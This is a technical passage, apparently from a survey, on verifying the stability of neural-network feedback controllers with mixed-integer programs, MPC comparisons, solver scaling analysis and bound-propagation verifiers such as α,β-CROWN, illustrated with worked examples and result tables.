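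An LQR start is convenient, but it requires a linearised system that LQR can stabilise, and it puts the network close to a linear controller. For the pendulum, Dai and colleagues instead started from arbitrary weights on the smallest box and relied on gradually enlarging it.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli used Wu and colleagues' pendulum and path-following car as test systems. They ran each form of V with five random seeds and allowed 15 minutes per run. All the networks for V had between 321 and 342 parameters. The quadratic V's matrix P stayed fixed, so only the controller adapted during training. The table gives the average number of verification rounds and the average certified area, before and after expanding the verified region.

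| Form of V | Pendulum: rounds | Area | Expanded | Path: rounds | Area | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.4 | 40 | 194 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Rectified network plus 1-norm | 9.4 | 25 | 112 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Input-convex plus 1-norm | 5.4 | 50 | 256 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Input-convex plus squared norm | 5.3 | 34 | 212 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 1.0 | 132 | 821 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
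| Quadratic | 1.0 | 60 | 324 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

Only one of the 60 runs failed, a pendulum run with the input-convex network and squared norm. The averages for that form count it as zero area, and excluding it would raise them from 34 and 212 to 42 and 264.

Building positivity into V did not by itself make training easier. The rectified network needs no positivity check, but it took the most rounds and certified the smallest areas on both systems. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network and the quadratic usually passed on the first attempt. Both lie between two multiples of the squared distance to the equilibrium, so neither can become very flat or very steep anywhere.

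The results come from only five seeds and vary widely. The input-convex network with the 1-norm certified an expanded pendulum area of 256 on average, with a standard deviation of 173. Training details also matter. Wu and colleagues' plain network certified an average area of 61 on the same pendulum and box, 50% more than the plain network here. The pendulum areas are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure how many distinct poses the controller can recover from, because they treat angles a full turn apart as different states and the training box extends almost two full turns to either side of upright.

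### Expanding the verified region

The expanded areas come from adding one ring of states at a time to the verified box after training. The procedure stops at the first ring that fails or at a preset limit on every state variable. The limit was 30 for the pendulum (training box 12) and 9 for the car (training box 3). Expansion took about two minutes for most forms on the pendulum and 10 to 35 seconds on the car.

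On the car, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network had the largest average area before the expansion, but afterwards the plain quadratic's was more than twice that of any network. More of the quadratic's rings passed, so its box grew from a width of 3 to an average of 6.4, while the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network's grew only to 4.0. Since area grows with the square of the width, the areas should increase by factors of 4.6 and 1.8, which match the table almost exactly.

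Ledesma Martin and Pauli take this as a sign that the quadratic generalises better outside the training region on this system. This is plausible because training does not control how a network V behaves beyond the states it trains on, while a quadratic keeps the same shape at any distance. On the pendulum, though, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network's box grew to 28.2, slightly more than the quadratic's 27.2, and its certified area remained about two and a half times as large as the quadratic's.

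The two constants that bound a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, μ and ν, also affect the result. In single runs on the pendulum with μ = 0.5, the expanded area fell from 1,511 with ν = 1 to 232 with ν = 16. A small ν/μ forces the sublevel sets to be nearly round, which suits a square box, but if the ratio is too small, V may not be flexible enough to pass verification. On the car, ν = 1 was again the best setting, but its expanded area of 27 was less than half the quadratic's average.

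## Comparing a network with a controller already known to be stable

The repair loops above need a learner because a newly trained controller comes without a Lyapunov function. If the network imitates a model predictive controller (MPC), the cost that the MPC minimises already serves as one. The mixed-integer program then only has to show that the network stays close enough to the MPC for the MPC's stability proof to apply to the network as well.

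### Why engineers replace a controller that works

At each step, an MPC plans N inputs ahead, applies the first one and plans again from the next state. With linear dynamics x⁺ = Ax + Bu and a quadratic cost, each plan is the solution of a quadratic program (QP). A controller in a refinery can take minutes to solve the QP, but one in a power converter may have less than a millisecond.

Explicit MPC avoids the online optimisation by computing the whole control law beforehand. The law is piecewise affine, so the controller only has to look up the region that contains the current state. However, the law can have thousands of regions. In Fabiani and Goulart (2021), *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, a system of masses joined by springs needs 2,235 regions, and 9,161 with one more control input. For the four other systems in that study, the computation had not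 finished after an hour.

A ReLU network needs little memory and requires the same amount of arithmetic at every state. Schwan and colleagues cite a system with two states and one input for which a network took 1.5 milliseconds to evaluate and used 17 kilobytes of memory, compared with 12.9 milliseconds and 518 kilobytes for explicit MPC.

An MPC law's stability guarantee does not carry over to a network that imitates it, even if the network's test error is low. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) reports simulations in which some networks with high test accuracy failed to stabilise the system. This is not surprising, since even a tiny constant offset in the input keeps the state from settling at its goal.

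### The cost of a plan as a Lyapunov function

The cost of a plan that starts at x₀ is

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_N(x_N).

The stage cost ℓ penalises distance from the equilibrium and use of the input. The plan must satisfy all limits on states and inputs and end in a terminal set, where an LQR controller can take over without breaking any limit. The terminal cost V_N is the cost of running the LQR controller forever from the plan's final state. J*(x) is the lowest cost of any plan from x.

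After the first input, the rest of the plan is still feasible, and one LQR step at the end completes it. The new plan no longer includes the first stage cost ℓ(x, u), and the stage cost of the added step equals the resulting decrease in terminal cost. Hence J*(x⁺) ≤ J*(x) − ℓ(x, u), so J* decreases at every step where x is not at the equilibrium.

The one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.2x + u serves as the example again, now with inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, a stage cost of 0.28x² + u² and a terminal cost of x². The LQR law is u = −0.6x, which gives x⁺ = 0.6x. It respects the input limits for |x| ≤ 0.5, and this interval is the terminal set. With a horizon of N = 1, the MPC applies −0.6x, clipped to the input limits, and a feasible plan exists whenever |x| ≤ 2/3.

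### Turning the MPC law into constraints

To compare the two controllers, the program has to contain the MPC law, and "the plan with the lowest cost" is not a linear constraint. The optimality conditions of the QP solve this problem. Once the dynamics have eliminated the planned states, the QP is to minimise

½zᵀHz + (Dx)ᵀz subject to Fz ≤ Gx + g,

where z holds the planned inputs and H is positive definite. Let s = Gx + g − Fz be the slack in the inequalities. Then z is the optimal plan exactly when there are multipliers λ with

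Hz + Dx + Fᵀλ = 0,

λ ≥ 0, s ≥ 0,

λᵢsᵢ = 0 for every i.

A multiplier measures how hard its inequality pushes against the plan, and an inequality with slack cannot push. Only the last condition is nonlinear, and it is an either-or choice, so one binary variable βᵢ per inequality can express it:

0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ Mβᵢ,

0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ M(1 − βᵢ).

In the example, the first condition is 4u + 2.4x + λ₁ − λ₂ = 0, where λ₁ is the multiplier for the upper input limit and λ₂ is the multiplier for the lower one. The terminal constraint has no effect for |x| ≤ 2/3. At x = 0.2, both multipliers are zero and u = −0.12. At x = 0.6, the unclipped optimum of −0.36 is below the lower limit, so β₂ = 1, u = −0.3 and λ₂ = 0.24.

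As with the bounds on a ReLU, an M that is too small would exclude states from the solver's search. Multipliers have no obvious upper limit, so Schwan and colleagues compute one with auxiliary linear programs. If those are unbounded, they add the binary constraints, stop the solver after a set time and use the best bound it has found.

The number of binary variables grows with the horizon. An MPC with two states and one input, each with an upper and a lower limit, has six inequalities per planned step, or 60 for N = 10, not counting those for the terminal set.

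### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

The simplest of the three tests that Schwan and colleagues propose uses a robust MPC as the baseline. Tube MPC, for example, assumes that the actual input differs from the commanded one by an unknown disturbance of at most γ̂. It plans with tightened limits, which leaves room for a linear feedback law to keep the true state within a small set E around the planned state.

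A network that imitates this controller applies the MPC's input plus an error, and the MPC cannot tell that error from a disturbance. The test therefore computes

γ = max |u_network(x) − u_MPC(x)| over the region,

with the largest entry of the difference as its size. Both laws consist of linear constraints with binary variables, so this is a MILP. If γ ≤ γ̂, the closed loop respects every limit and converges to E from all states at which the tube MPC has a plan. Convergence to the equilibrium itself requires switching to the linear feedback law inside E, so the proof covers the network together with that switch.

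The test is cautious because it allows for the largest error at every state, always in the worst direction. Requiring the baseline controller to tolerate this error also shrinks the set of states it can stabilize. In the one-dimensional example, an input of 0.3 can bring back any state with |x| below 1.5, but only those with |x| below 1 if a disturbance of 0.1 can act against it.

### Checking that the MPC cost falls

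The other two tests use an ordinary MPC and ask whether J* is also a Lyapunov function for the network's closed loop. The direct test looks for the largest violation of

J*(x⁺) ≤ J*(x) − ε|x|²,

where x⁺ is the next state under the network and |x| is now the ordinary length of x.

J*(x) has a minus sign in the violation, so maximising the violation automatically selects the optimal plan from x. J*(x⁺) has a plus sign, so the solver would select the worst plan from x⁺ unless a constraint forced it to use the optimal one. This makes the problem a bilevel program, in which one constraint is itself an optimisation problem. Replacing that inner problem with its optimality conditions gives an ordinary MIQP with a nonconvex objective, as with a quadratic V. Schwan and colleagues also considered replacing the inner problem with its dual, the standard approach in robust optimisation, but judged the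 resulting program almost impossible to solve by branch and bound.

The second test checks a condition that is sufficient for this decrease. From every state there must be a feasible plan that begins with the network's input u and satisfies

J(plan) − J*(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ε|x|².

The network's first move may thus increase the plan's cost, but by less than the stage cost that the step removes. J* then decreases by the same shifting argument as before. The condition is stricter than the direct one because the plan has only N − 1 steps left at x⁺, whereas the direct test allows a new plan of N steps.

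Suppose a poorly trained network in the one-dimensional example outputs u = −0.25x. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.95x, which is stable but converges slowly. From x = 0.6 the state moves to 0.57, which is outside the terminal set, so no one-step plan can begin with the network's input and the sufficient test fails. The direct test passes because J* falls at every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 2/3, including x = 0.6, where it falls from 0.367 to 0.328.

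Passing either MIQP test proves convergence from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium if the network is continuous and outputs exactly the right control input at the equilibrium. This neighbourhood may be smaller than the region on which the test passed, because a trajectory can leave that region. Schwan and colleagues compute an outer bound on the stable region by solving further MILPs. For an inner bound, they use the network's Lipschitz constant to fit a ball, then take a sublevel set of J* within it.

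### The DC-DC converter

A DC-DC converter changes one direct voltage into another by switching rapidly. In the case study of Schwan and colleagues, the two states are a current and a voltage, and the input is the duty cycle, the fraction of time the switch is on. The controller runs 10,000 times per second on a cheap 80-megahertz microcontroller. The model is a linearisation of the real converter.

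| | Ordinary MPC | Tube MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 | 20 |
| Network | piecewise affine, with a small QP of 3 variables as a layer | 2 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs |
| Largest error | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| Tolerated error | not defined | 0.1 |
| Tests passed | sufficient and direct (MIQP) | error against disturbance (MILP) |

Both networks learned from 5,000 samples. The first network passed both MIQP tests even though its error peaks at 0.24, which is about a quarter of the duty cycle's range and well over twice what the tube MPC tolerates. This peak occurs at zero current and a voltage of 6.79, close to the upper limit of 7 and far from the target of 5. Unlike the disturbance test, the MIQP tests account for where an error occurs and in which direction.

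In return, the disturbance test certifies the second network on the entire feasible set of the tube MPC. For the first network, the outer estimate covers much of the feasible set, but the ball-based inner estimate is very small, so the proven region of attraction remains modest.

The first network also ran on the hardware. Each evaluation took between 22 and 27.5 microseconds of the 100 available, and the converter settled 2.33 milliseconds after start-up without exceeding its limits.

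Schwan and colleagues measured solve times on a separate series of ReLU networks that imitate the ordinary MPC, using a 32-thread workstation. For small networks, computing the largest error was faster than either MIQP test. For larger ones, both MIQP tests were faster, although nonconvex MIQPs are supposed to be harder. The sufficient test was faster than the direct one, so engineers have a reason to try it first. All of these runs compare well with a statistical method that, by their account, took roughly 500 hours on a problem of similar size and gave only 99% confidence.

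### The earlier test with a Lipschitz constant

Fabiani and Goulart also start from an ordinary MPC, but they require both the largest error and the Lipschitz constant of the error to be small. If the largest error is below a threshold ζ, the state converges to a sublevel set of J* around the equilibrium. If this set also lies inside the region where the MPC coincides with LQR, and the Lipschitz constant is below a second threshold ϑ, the state converges to the equilibrium itself, because the error shrinks along with the state.

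Both numbers are found by solving MILPs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gain of the error over all its linear pieces, so computing it requires the gain of the MPC law. For fixed binary variables β, that law is u = Kx + k. Fabiani and Goulart add one copy of the optimality conditions per state variable, with the same β but with x shifted by one unit along that variable. The resulting changes in u are the columns of K, so the MILP can include K without listing the regions.

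The thresholds come from worst-case inequalities. If powers of the LQR closed-loop matrix shrink at least as fast as ςλᵗ, then

ϑ = −λ ln λ / (s′ς),

where s′ accounts for the size of B. In the one-dimensional example, λ = 0.6 and the other constants are 1, so ϑ is about 0.31. The network u = −0.25x differs from the LQR law by 0.35x and fails, although the loop remains stable for any such difference below 0.4x.

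The main experiments use chains of two to four masses, with four to eight states and up to three inputs:

| System | Neurons | Largest error | ζ | Lipschitz constant | ϑ | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 22 s |
| b | 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 225 s |
| c | 73 | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1,457 s |
| d | 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 868 s |
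| e | 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 1,119 s |
| f | 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3,497 s |

All six networks meet the first threshold, but c and f miss the second by a wide margin. In simulations from 1,000 starting states, however, the trajectories of c and f had a cost only about 0.001% higher than those of the MPC. Failing a sufficient test therefore does not show that a controller is unstable. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) point out in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even for a network with a single neuron, so some gap between the controllers that are stable and those a test can certify is hard to avoid.

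Fabiani and Goulart used numerical estimates for several of the constants that determine ζ, so the thresholds for passing are not themselves proven. They also chose a setting that tolerates nearly the largest possible error but guarantees only a 0.01% fall in J* per step. At 0.1 seconds per step, J* could take more than 11 minutes to halve, although the simulated trajectories were nearly identical to the MPC's.

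Schwan and colleagues compared this test with their direct one on a double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes along a line. The larger networks had errors below 0.167, the threshold for convergence to a neighbourhood. No network had an error below 0.001, the threshold for bringing the state into the LQR region, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude above the limit of 0.044. The direct test proved asymptotic stability for most of the same networks, including very small ones. It failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to the randomness of training. This failure shows only that J* is not a Lyapunov function for the network's closed loop.

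### Doing without the baseline

All these tests need an MPC law that already stabilises the system and a linear model that is accurate over the whole region. A pendulum that swings through a full turn has no such model. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) somewhat relaxes the need for an accurate linear model by applying the error and Lipschitz computations to systems whose matrices can vary within a known polytope. It uses other stabilising controllers as the baseline.

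*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) keeps the linear model but does not compare the network with the MPC. If the network's linear law near the equilibrium has no offset and passes the eigenvalue test described earlier, every trajectory that starts in some small polytope stays there and converges to the equilibrium. The paper then checks exactly whether every trajectory from a larger starting set is inside this polytope after k steps. This takes one MILP per side of the polytope, each containing k copies of the network and the dynamics. If the check fails, k may just be too small.

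A trained network rarely has exactly zero offset, so Karg and Lucia correct its last layer. They solve a small convex problem to find the smallest change in weights that makes the network equal to the LQR law near the equilibrium. This works if enough neurons with independent weights are active near the equilibrium, and it needs no retraining. In their example, with two states and ten hidden neurons, the original network left the state slightly off target, while the corrected one reached the equilibrium. Six steps were enough to prove convergence from the whole starting set. The six-step mixed-integer program has up to 72 binary variables, compared with 12 for a single step, including those for the two extra ReLUs that enforce the input limits.

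## How the cost grows with network size and number of states

The number of binary variables in the decrease check grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the solving time can grow exponentially with that number. In 2021, Dai and colleagues called this the biggest challenge of their approach.

### Counting the binary variables

For the pendulum, the hidden layers have 5 and 5 neurons in the dynamics network, 2 and 2 in the controller, and 8, 4 and 4 in the Lyapunov network. With the Lyapunov network counted twice, the sum is

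(5 + 5) + (2 + 2) + 2 × (8 + 4 + 4) = 46.

The same sum gives 72 for the planar quadrotor and 116 for the 3D quadrotor. Adding the 1-norms and actuator limits gives the totals tabulated earlier, 52, 88 and 148. All of these are upper bounds, because every neuron is counted as undecided.

Fifty-two binary variables have 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15, combinations of values. A solver that tried a thousand per second would need about 140,000 years. Yet a training run for the pendulum over a small box of states took 8.4 seconds on average, including every call to the solver.

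Part of the explanation is that branch and bound discards large groups of combinations at once. Most combinations also do not occur at any state. With two state variables, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. The 8 first-layer neurons of the pendulum's Lyapunov network can therefore produce at most 37 of their 256 on-off combinations. Each later layer cuts every existing piece again in the same way. Multiplying the maximum counts for all the layers of the pendulum program gives fewer than 10^11 combinations, about one in 47,000 of the 2^52.

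This count shows how the number of states affects the cost, though it is not an exact limit on the solver's work, because the solver may not detect from a relaxation that a combination is empty. In d dimensions, n planes can produce at most as many pieces as there are ways to choose d or fewer of them. The first layer of the 3D quadrotor's Lyapunov network has 16 neurons. With two states, they could produce at most 137 of the 65,536 combinations, but with the quadrotor's twelve states they can produce up to 64,839, so hardly any are ruled out in advance.

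### What the complexity results prove

In their 2017 paper on the Reluplex verifier, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given region with flat sides whose output satisfies a set of linear inequalities. "NP" means that a yes answer is quick to confirm. Here, one linear program can confirm it, given the on-off modes at such an input. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a method that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all of those problems.

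*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that uses such a translation to turn random 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula combines true-or-false variables into clauses of three parts, and a clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. The question is whether any assignment of the variables makes all the clauses hold. Each formula becomes a network whose single hidden layer has one neuron per clause and two per variable.

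With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or not b or c" can become the neuron

max(0, b − a − c),

which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network also has to detect fractions. For each variable x, two neurons can form the tent

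max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½),

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up the tents. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is then an assignment that satisfies the formula.

These networks are hard for a mixed-integer solver because the first relaxation is feasible whether or not the formula has a solution, so the solver has to branch. When every variable is ½, each clause neuron outputs 0, and the big-M relaxation allows max(0, x − ½) in each tent to be as high as ¼, which makes the tent zero. This point therefore satisfies the relaxed constraints for every formula.

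Finding a counterexample is thus NP-complete in general, and proving that none exists is co-NP-complete. The translation shows that these problems remain hard with a single hidden layer. Yarbrough and colleagues' continuous-time result shows that they also remain hard when the property is a Lyapunov condition.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases as the size grows, so it does not determine how long a particular network takes to verify. A trained controller is not built to encode a formula. The translation uses one network input for each variable in the formula, so a network with two inputs and one hidden layer cannot encode a large formula this way. If the numbers of states and layers are fixed, the number of linear regions grows only polynomially with layer width.

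Verification times also vary greatly among networks of the same size. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times for the benchmark's 186 instances ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Those times come from early verifiers, whereas the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance.

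### What drives the solving time

#### Undecided neurons

The number of undecided neurons matters more than the total number. A benchmark called Relusplitter isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that neurons with a known sign become undecided, while the network still computes the same function. For example, a neuron whose input y always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs y and needs no binary variable. The formula

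y = 2 + max(0, y − 2) − max(0, 2 − y)

gives the same output but has two undecided neurons. The competition gave the rewritten instances three times the time limit.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli recently timed their Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks at a fixed size, varying only ν, which limits how steep the inner network can be. On the pendulum, one round of training and verification took 74 seconds with ν = 2, 101 with ν = 4, 152 with ν = 8 and 162 with ν = 16. On the path-following car, one round took between 45 and 50 seconds for every ν up to 8, but with ν = 16 two rounds took 867 seconds. A likely reason is that steeper layers widen the bounds on later neurons, leaving more of them undecided. Each figure comes from a single run, so the jump at ν = 16 may partly be chance.

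#### Depth

Interval arithmetic shows why deeper networks are harder to verify. The half-width of a neuron's input range is the sum of the half-widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If every neuron has ten inputs with weights of 0.3 or −0.3, each layer triples the half-width and a ReLU whose input range is centred on zero then halves it, so the range grows by half per layer. The range is 26 times as wide in the ninth layer as in the first, and the pendulum's path to V(x⁺) is nine layers deep. The true range usually grows much less, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

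In 2022, Schwan and colleagues found that the time to compute the largest error between a network and an MPC grew exponentially with both the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer. They still recommend deep networks, because the range of functions a network can represent grows faster with depth than with width, so a deep network may need fewer neurons for the same task. Their experiment did not test this advice, since it did not compare networks of equal accuracy.

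#### Region, cells and number of states

Dividing a box into cells makes each program easier because fewer neurons are undecided in a smaller region. With two states, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, which crosses at most 19 of the 100 cells in a ten-by-ten grid. The neuron is undecided only in those cells, so the 8 first-layer neurons in the pendulum's Lyapunov network add an average of at most 1.52 binary variables per cell.

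The same approach fails with twelve states. Halving each range already makes 4,096 cells, and a plane through the centre that is not parallel to any axis passes through 4,094 of them. A neuron that switches between active and inactive at this plane can still be either in those cells.

The number of cells used to enclose nonlinear dynamics grows in the same way. Wu and colleagues needed roughly 400 cells for the cart-pole, where they divided only two variables, but dividing four variables as finely would take about 160,000. If each cell took one second, the larger grid would take more than three hours on 14 parallel workers, the number Ledesma Martin and Pauli used.

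Schwan and colleagues state that the complexity of their method does not depend on the number of states. Their timing experiments do not test this claim, because they all used the same converter with two states. The state variables are continuous and add no binary variables themselves, but in the comparison with an MPC, an extra state with an upper and a lower limit adds two inequalities per planned step, or 20 binary variables for a horizon of 10. The solving time rose when Schwan and colleagues lengthened the horizon from 5 to 20 steps, which also adds inequalities.

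#### How close the violation comes to zero

A controller that barely passes takes longer to verify than one that passes easily. Suppose the relaxation overestimates the violation in a cell by at most K times the cell's width, and V falls by at least c times the distance to the equilibrium. A cell at distance r then passes once its width is below cr/K. If V falls half as fast, the cells must be half as wide in every direction, so their number doubles once per state variable, giving 4 times as many cells for the pendulum and 4,096 times as many for the 3D quadrotor.

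Under the same assumptions, shrinking the excluded ball takes much less computation. Cells can be larger further from the equilibrium, so the layer between r/2 and r needs about as many cells as the layer between r and 2r. Each halving of the ball's radius therefore adds roughly the same number of cells. A uniform grid lacks this advantage because its cells are as small at the edge of the box as near the ball.

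#### Linear or quadratic objective

The results of Ledesma Martin and Pauli can be used to estimate how long verification takes with a quadratic objective. They report the total time for joint training and verification, the number of rounds, and the time for an earlier phase that trains V alone. Both phases use 500 training passes per round, so the average time per round minus the time of the earlier phase is roughly the time for verification. The last column gives the time for expanding the verified region divided by the number of units added to its width.

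| Form of V | Program | Pendulum: training box | Car: training box | Pendulum: per unit of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | MILP | 10 s | 9 s | 8 s |
| Rectified network plus 1-norm | MILP | 10 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Input-convex plus 1-norm | MILP | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Input-convex plus squared norm | MIQP | 26 s | 15 s | 8 s |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | MIQP | 21 s | 16 s | 8 s |

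On the training box, the quadratic programs took about two to three times as long as the linear ones. During expansion, the two took almost the same time, possibly because expansion only checks states far from the equilibrium, where V falls by a wide margin and the solver needs little branching. Most of the 8 seconds may then go into computing bounds and setting up the programs. The estimates are rough because joint training also updates the controller and the averages come from at most five runs.

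A program with a linear objective isn't always faster to solve. Both MIQP tests of Schwan and colleagues, described earlier, became faster than their MILP test on larger networks. But those programs check different properties of the same controller, whereas the two input-convex rows above differ only in the norm added to V.

### Finding the cause in the solver's log

A solver's log first gives the size of the program after preprocessing. It then lists the number of subproblems explored and still open, the largest violation found so far, and the upper bound on the violation. These figures often show which factor is slowing the solver.

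| Driver | Sign in the log | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided neurons | Many binary variables remain after preprocessing | Tighter neuron bounds; a smaller Lyapunov network |
| Depth | The first upper bound is far above any violation found | Bounds from linear programs; fewer layers; stronger encodings |
| Large region | Binary variables and first upper bound both drop sharply on a smaller box | Splitting the box |
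| Many states | Few subproblems turn out to be infeasible, and splitting the box helps little | Splitting on neurons; a smaller verified region |
| Many cells | Each program finishes quickly, but there are thousands | Parallel runs; small cells only where the bounds are loose |
| Violation close to zero | The largest violation stays at zero while the upper bound creeps down | A smaller margin ε; a larger excluded ball; retraining for a faster decrease |
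| Quadratic objective | The solver reports a nonconvex model and also splits continuous variables | A piecewise-linear V; narrower ranges for the variables in products |

Most solvers also print a relative gap, which is the difference between the upper bound and the best value found, divided by the best value. The gap is misleading when the best value is zero or close to it, as in a successful proof over a box that contains the equilibrium, so the upper bound is a better measure of progress.

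Several factors can slow the solver at once. Running the same program on a box half as wide helps separate them. If the solve time barely changes, the difficulty probably lies near the equilibrium, and tighter neuron bounds at the edge of the box won't help much.

### Mixed-integer programs in the verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP compares verifiers on equal-cost hardware. In 2025, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a time-out scored zero. The time limits for all instances in a benchmark could total at most six hours, so a mixed-integer program that takes a day to solve would have timed out.

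Seven tools appeared in the final ranking, and none relied on a mixed-integer program alone. For smaller networks, the winner, α,β-CROWN, computes tight bounds on the neurons by propagating linear bounds through the network, then solves a mixed-integer program with Gurobi. For larger networks, it runs its own branch and bound on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses Gurobi only for linear programs and handles the case distinctions itself. Mixed-integer programming therefore plays a supporting role in these general-purpose verifiers, but the benchmarks were mostly image classifiers and other networks much larger than a typical verified controller.

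The benchmark closest to this problem is LSNC-ReLU, which uses a planar quadrotor. Its network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Each instance covers a random ring of states where V lies between two values, so the region depends on V. The benchmark was in the extended track because fewer than half of the participating teams had voted to include it in the regular track. Judging by the tool descriptions in Kaulen and colleagues, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT took part in it. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the field as a whole performs on Lyapunov conditions. A related benchmark on certificates for control systems, with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, was in the regular track.

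### The accuracy lost by keeping networks small

Limiting the number of binary variables also limits how accurately a network can model the machine. Dai and colleagues, for example, had to accept a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ in their model of the 3D quadrotor.

Suppose V changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the fitted network's prediction of the next state is off by a distance e. V at the true next state can then exceed V at the predicted one by up to L·e, so a proof for the fitted network guarantees a decrease on the true dynamics only where the required decrease εV exceeds L·e. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a typical error of 0.001. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, an error of that size leaves states with V below 0.1 uncovered. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ raises the typical error to 0.01 and the limit to V = 1. The error at some states will be larger than the typical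 one, so some states above these limits may also be uncovered.

Dai and colleagues point out that linear control has a similar weakness. When they simulated the 3D quadrotor's original equations under an LQR controller, the quadratic Lyapunov function that is valid for the linearised system also sometimes increased.

Widening both hidden layers of the 3D quadrotor's dynamics network from 10 to 20 neurons would add 20 binary variables and multiply the worst-case number of combinations by about a million. Removing ten neurons from the Lyapunov network would bring the number of binary variables back to 148, because each one accounts for two, but training might then fail to find a V that satisfies the decrease condition.

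## Verifiers for networks too large for a mixed-integer solver

When a mixed-integer program takes too long to solve, an engineer can shrink the networks or switch to a verifier that spends less time on each subproblem, such as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition. Like a mixed-integer solver, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, but it bounds the violation in each subproblem with a few matrix products instead of solving a linear program. These bounds are often looser, so the search needs more splits, but a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them for thousands of subproblems at once.

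### Passing linear bounds through the layers

The bound on the violation over a region takes four steps:

1. Bound each neuron's input over the region, for example with interval arithmetic.
2. Enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If its input y lies between L and U, the upper line runs from (L, 0) to (U, U). The lower line is αy, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. Write the violation in terms of the last layer's outputs. Replace each output by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. Repeat this for each earlier layer until only the state variables remain.
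4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the box by setting each state variable to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

For example, the one-dimensional controller from the earlier sections has the closed loop x⁺ = 1.2x + h₂ − 0.15, with h₁ = max(0, x + 0.15) and h₂ = max(0, 0.3 − h₁). Let V = |x| and let the box be |x| ≤ 0.7. As before, the two quantities to bound are x⁺ − |x| and −x⁺ − |x|.

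For x⁺ − |x|, the input of h₂ lies between −0.55 and 0.3, so the upper line gives h₂ ≤ 0.3 − 0.353h₁. Here h₁ has a negative coefficient, so its lower line applies: h₁ ≥ α(x + 0.15). The absolute value needs a line too, |x| ≥ cx, where c can be any number from −1 to 1. Together,

x⁺ − |x| ≤ (1.2 − 0.353α − c)x + 0.15 − 0.053α.

With α = 0, the best c is 1, which gives a bound of 0.29. With α = 1 and c = 0.847, the x term vanishes and the bound is 0.097, the same as the mixed-integer solver's first linear program gave on this box. Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune these slopes, the α in its name, by gradient descent without risking a false proof.

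### Splitting the state box or the neurons

A bound of 0.097 is inconclusive, so the verifier has to split the problem. Suppose it cuts the box at x = 0. On the right half, h₁ is always on and the input of h₂ is 0.15 − x, which lies between −0.55 and 0.15. The upper line is now h₂ ≤ 0.15 − 0.214x, and the lower line with α = 1 is h₂ ≥ 0.15 − x. The next state therefore lies between 0.2x and 0.986x, so V falls by at least 1.4%. The left half is symmetric, so one cut completes the proof.

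The bound depends on where the verifier cuts. If it had cut at x = 0.2, the equilibrium would have been inside the left cell, where the best bound is 0.021. Cutting at the equilibrium removed this slack because the bounding lines then passed through the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues therefore changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium.

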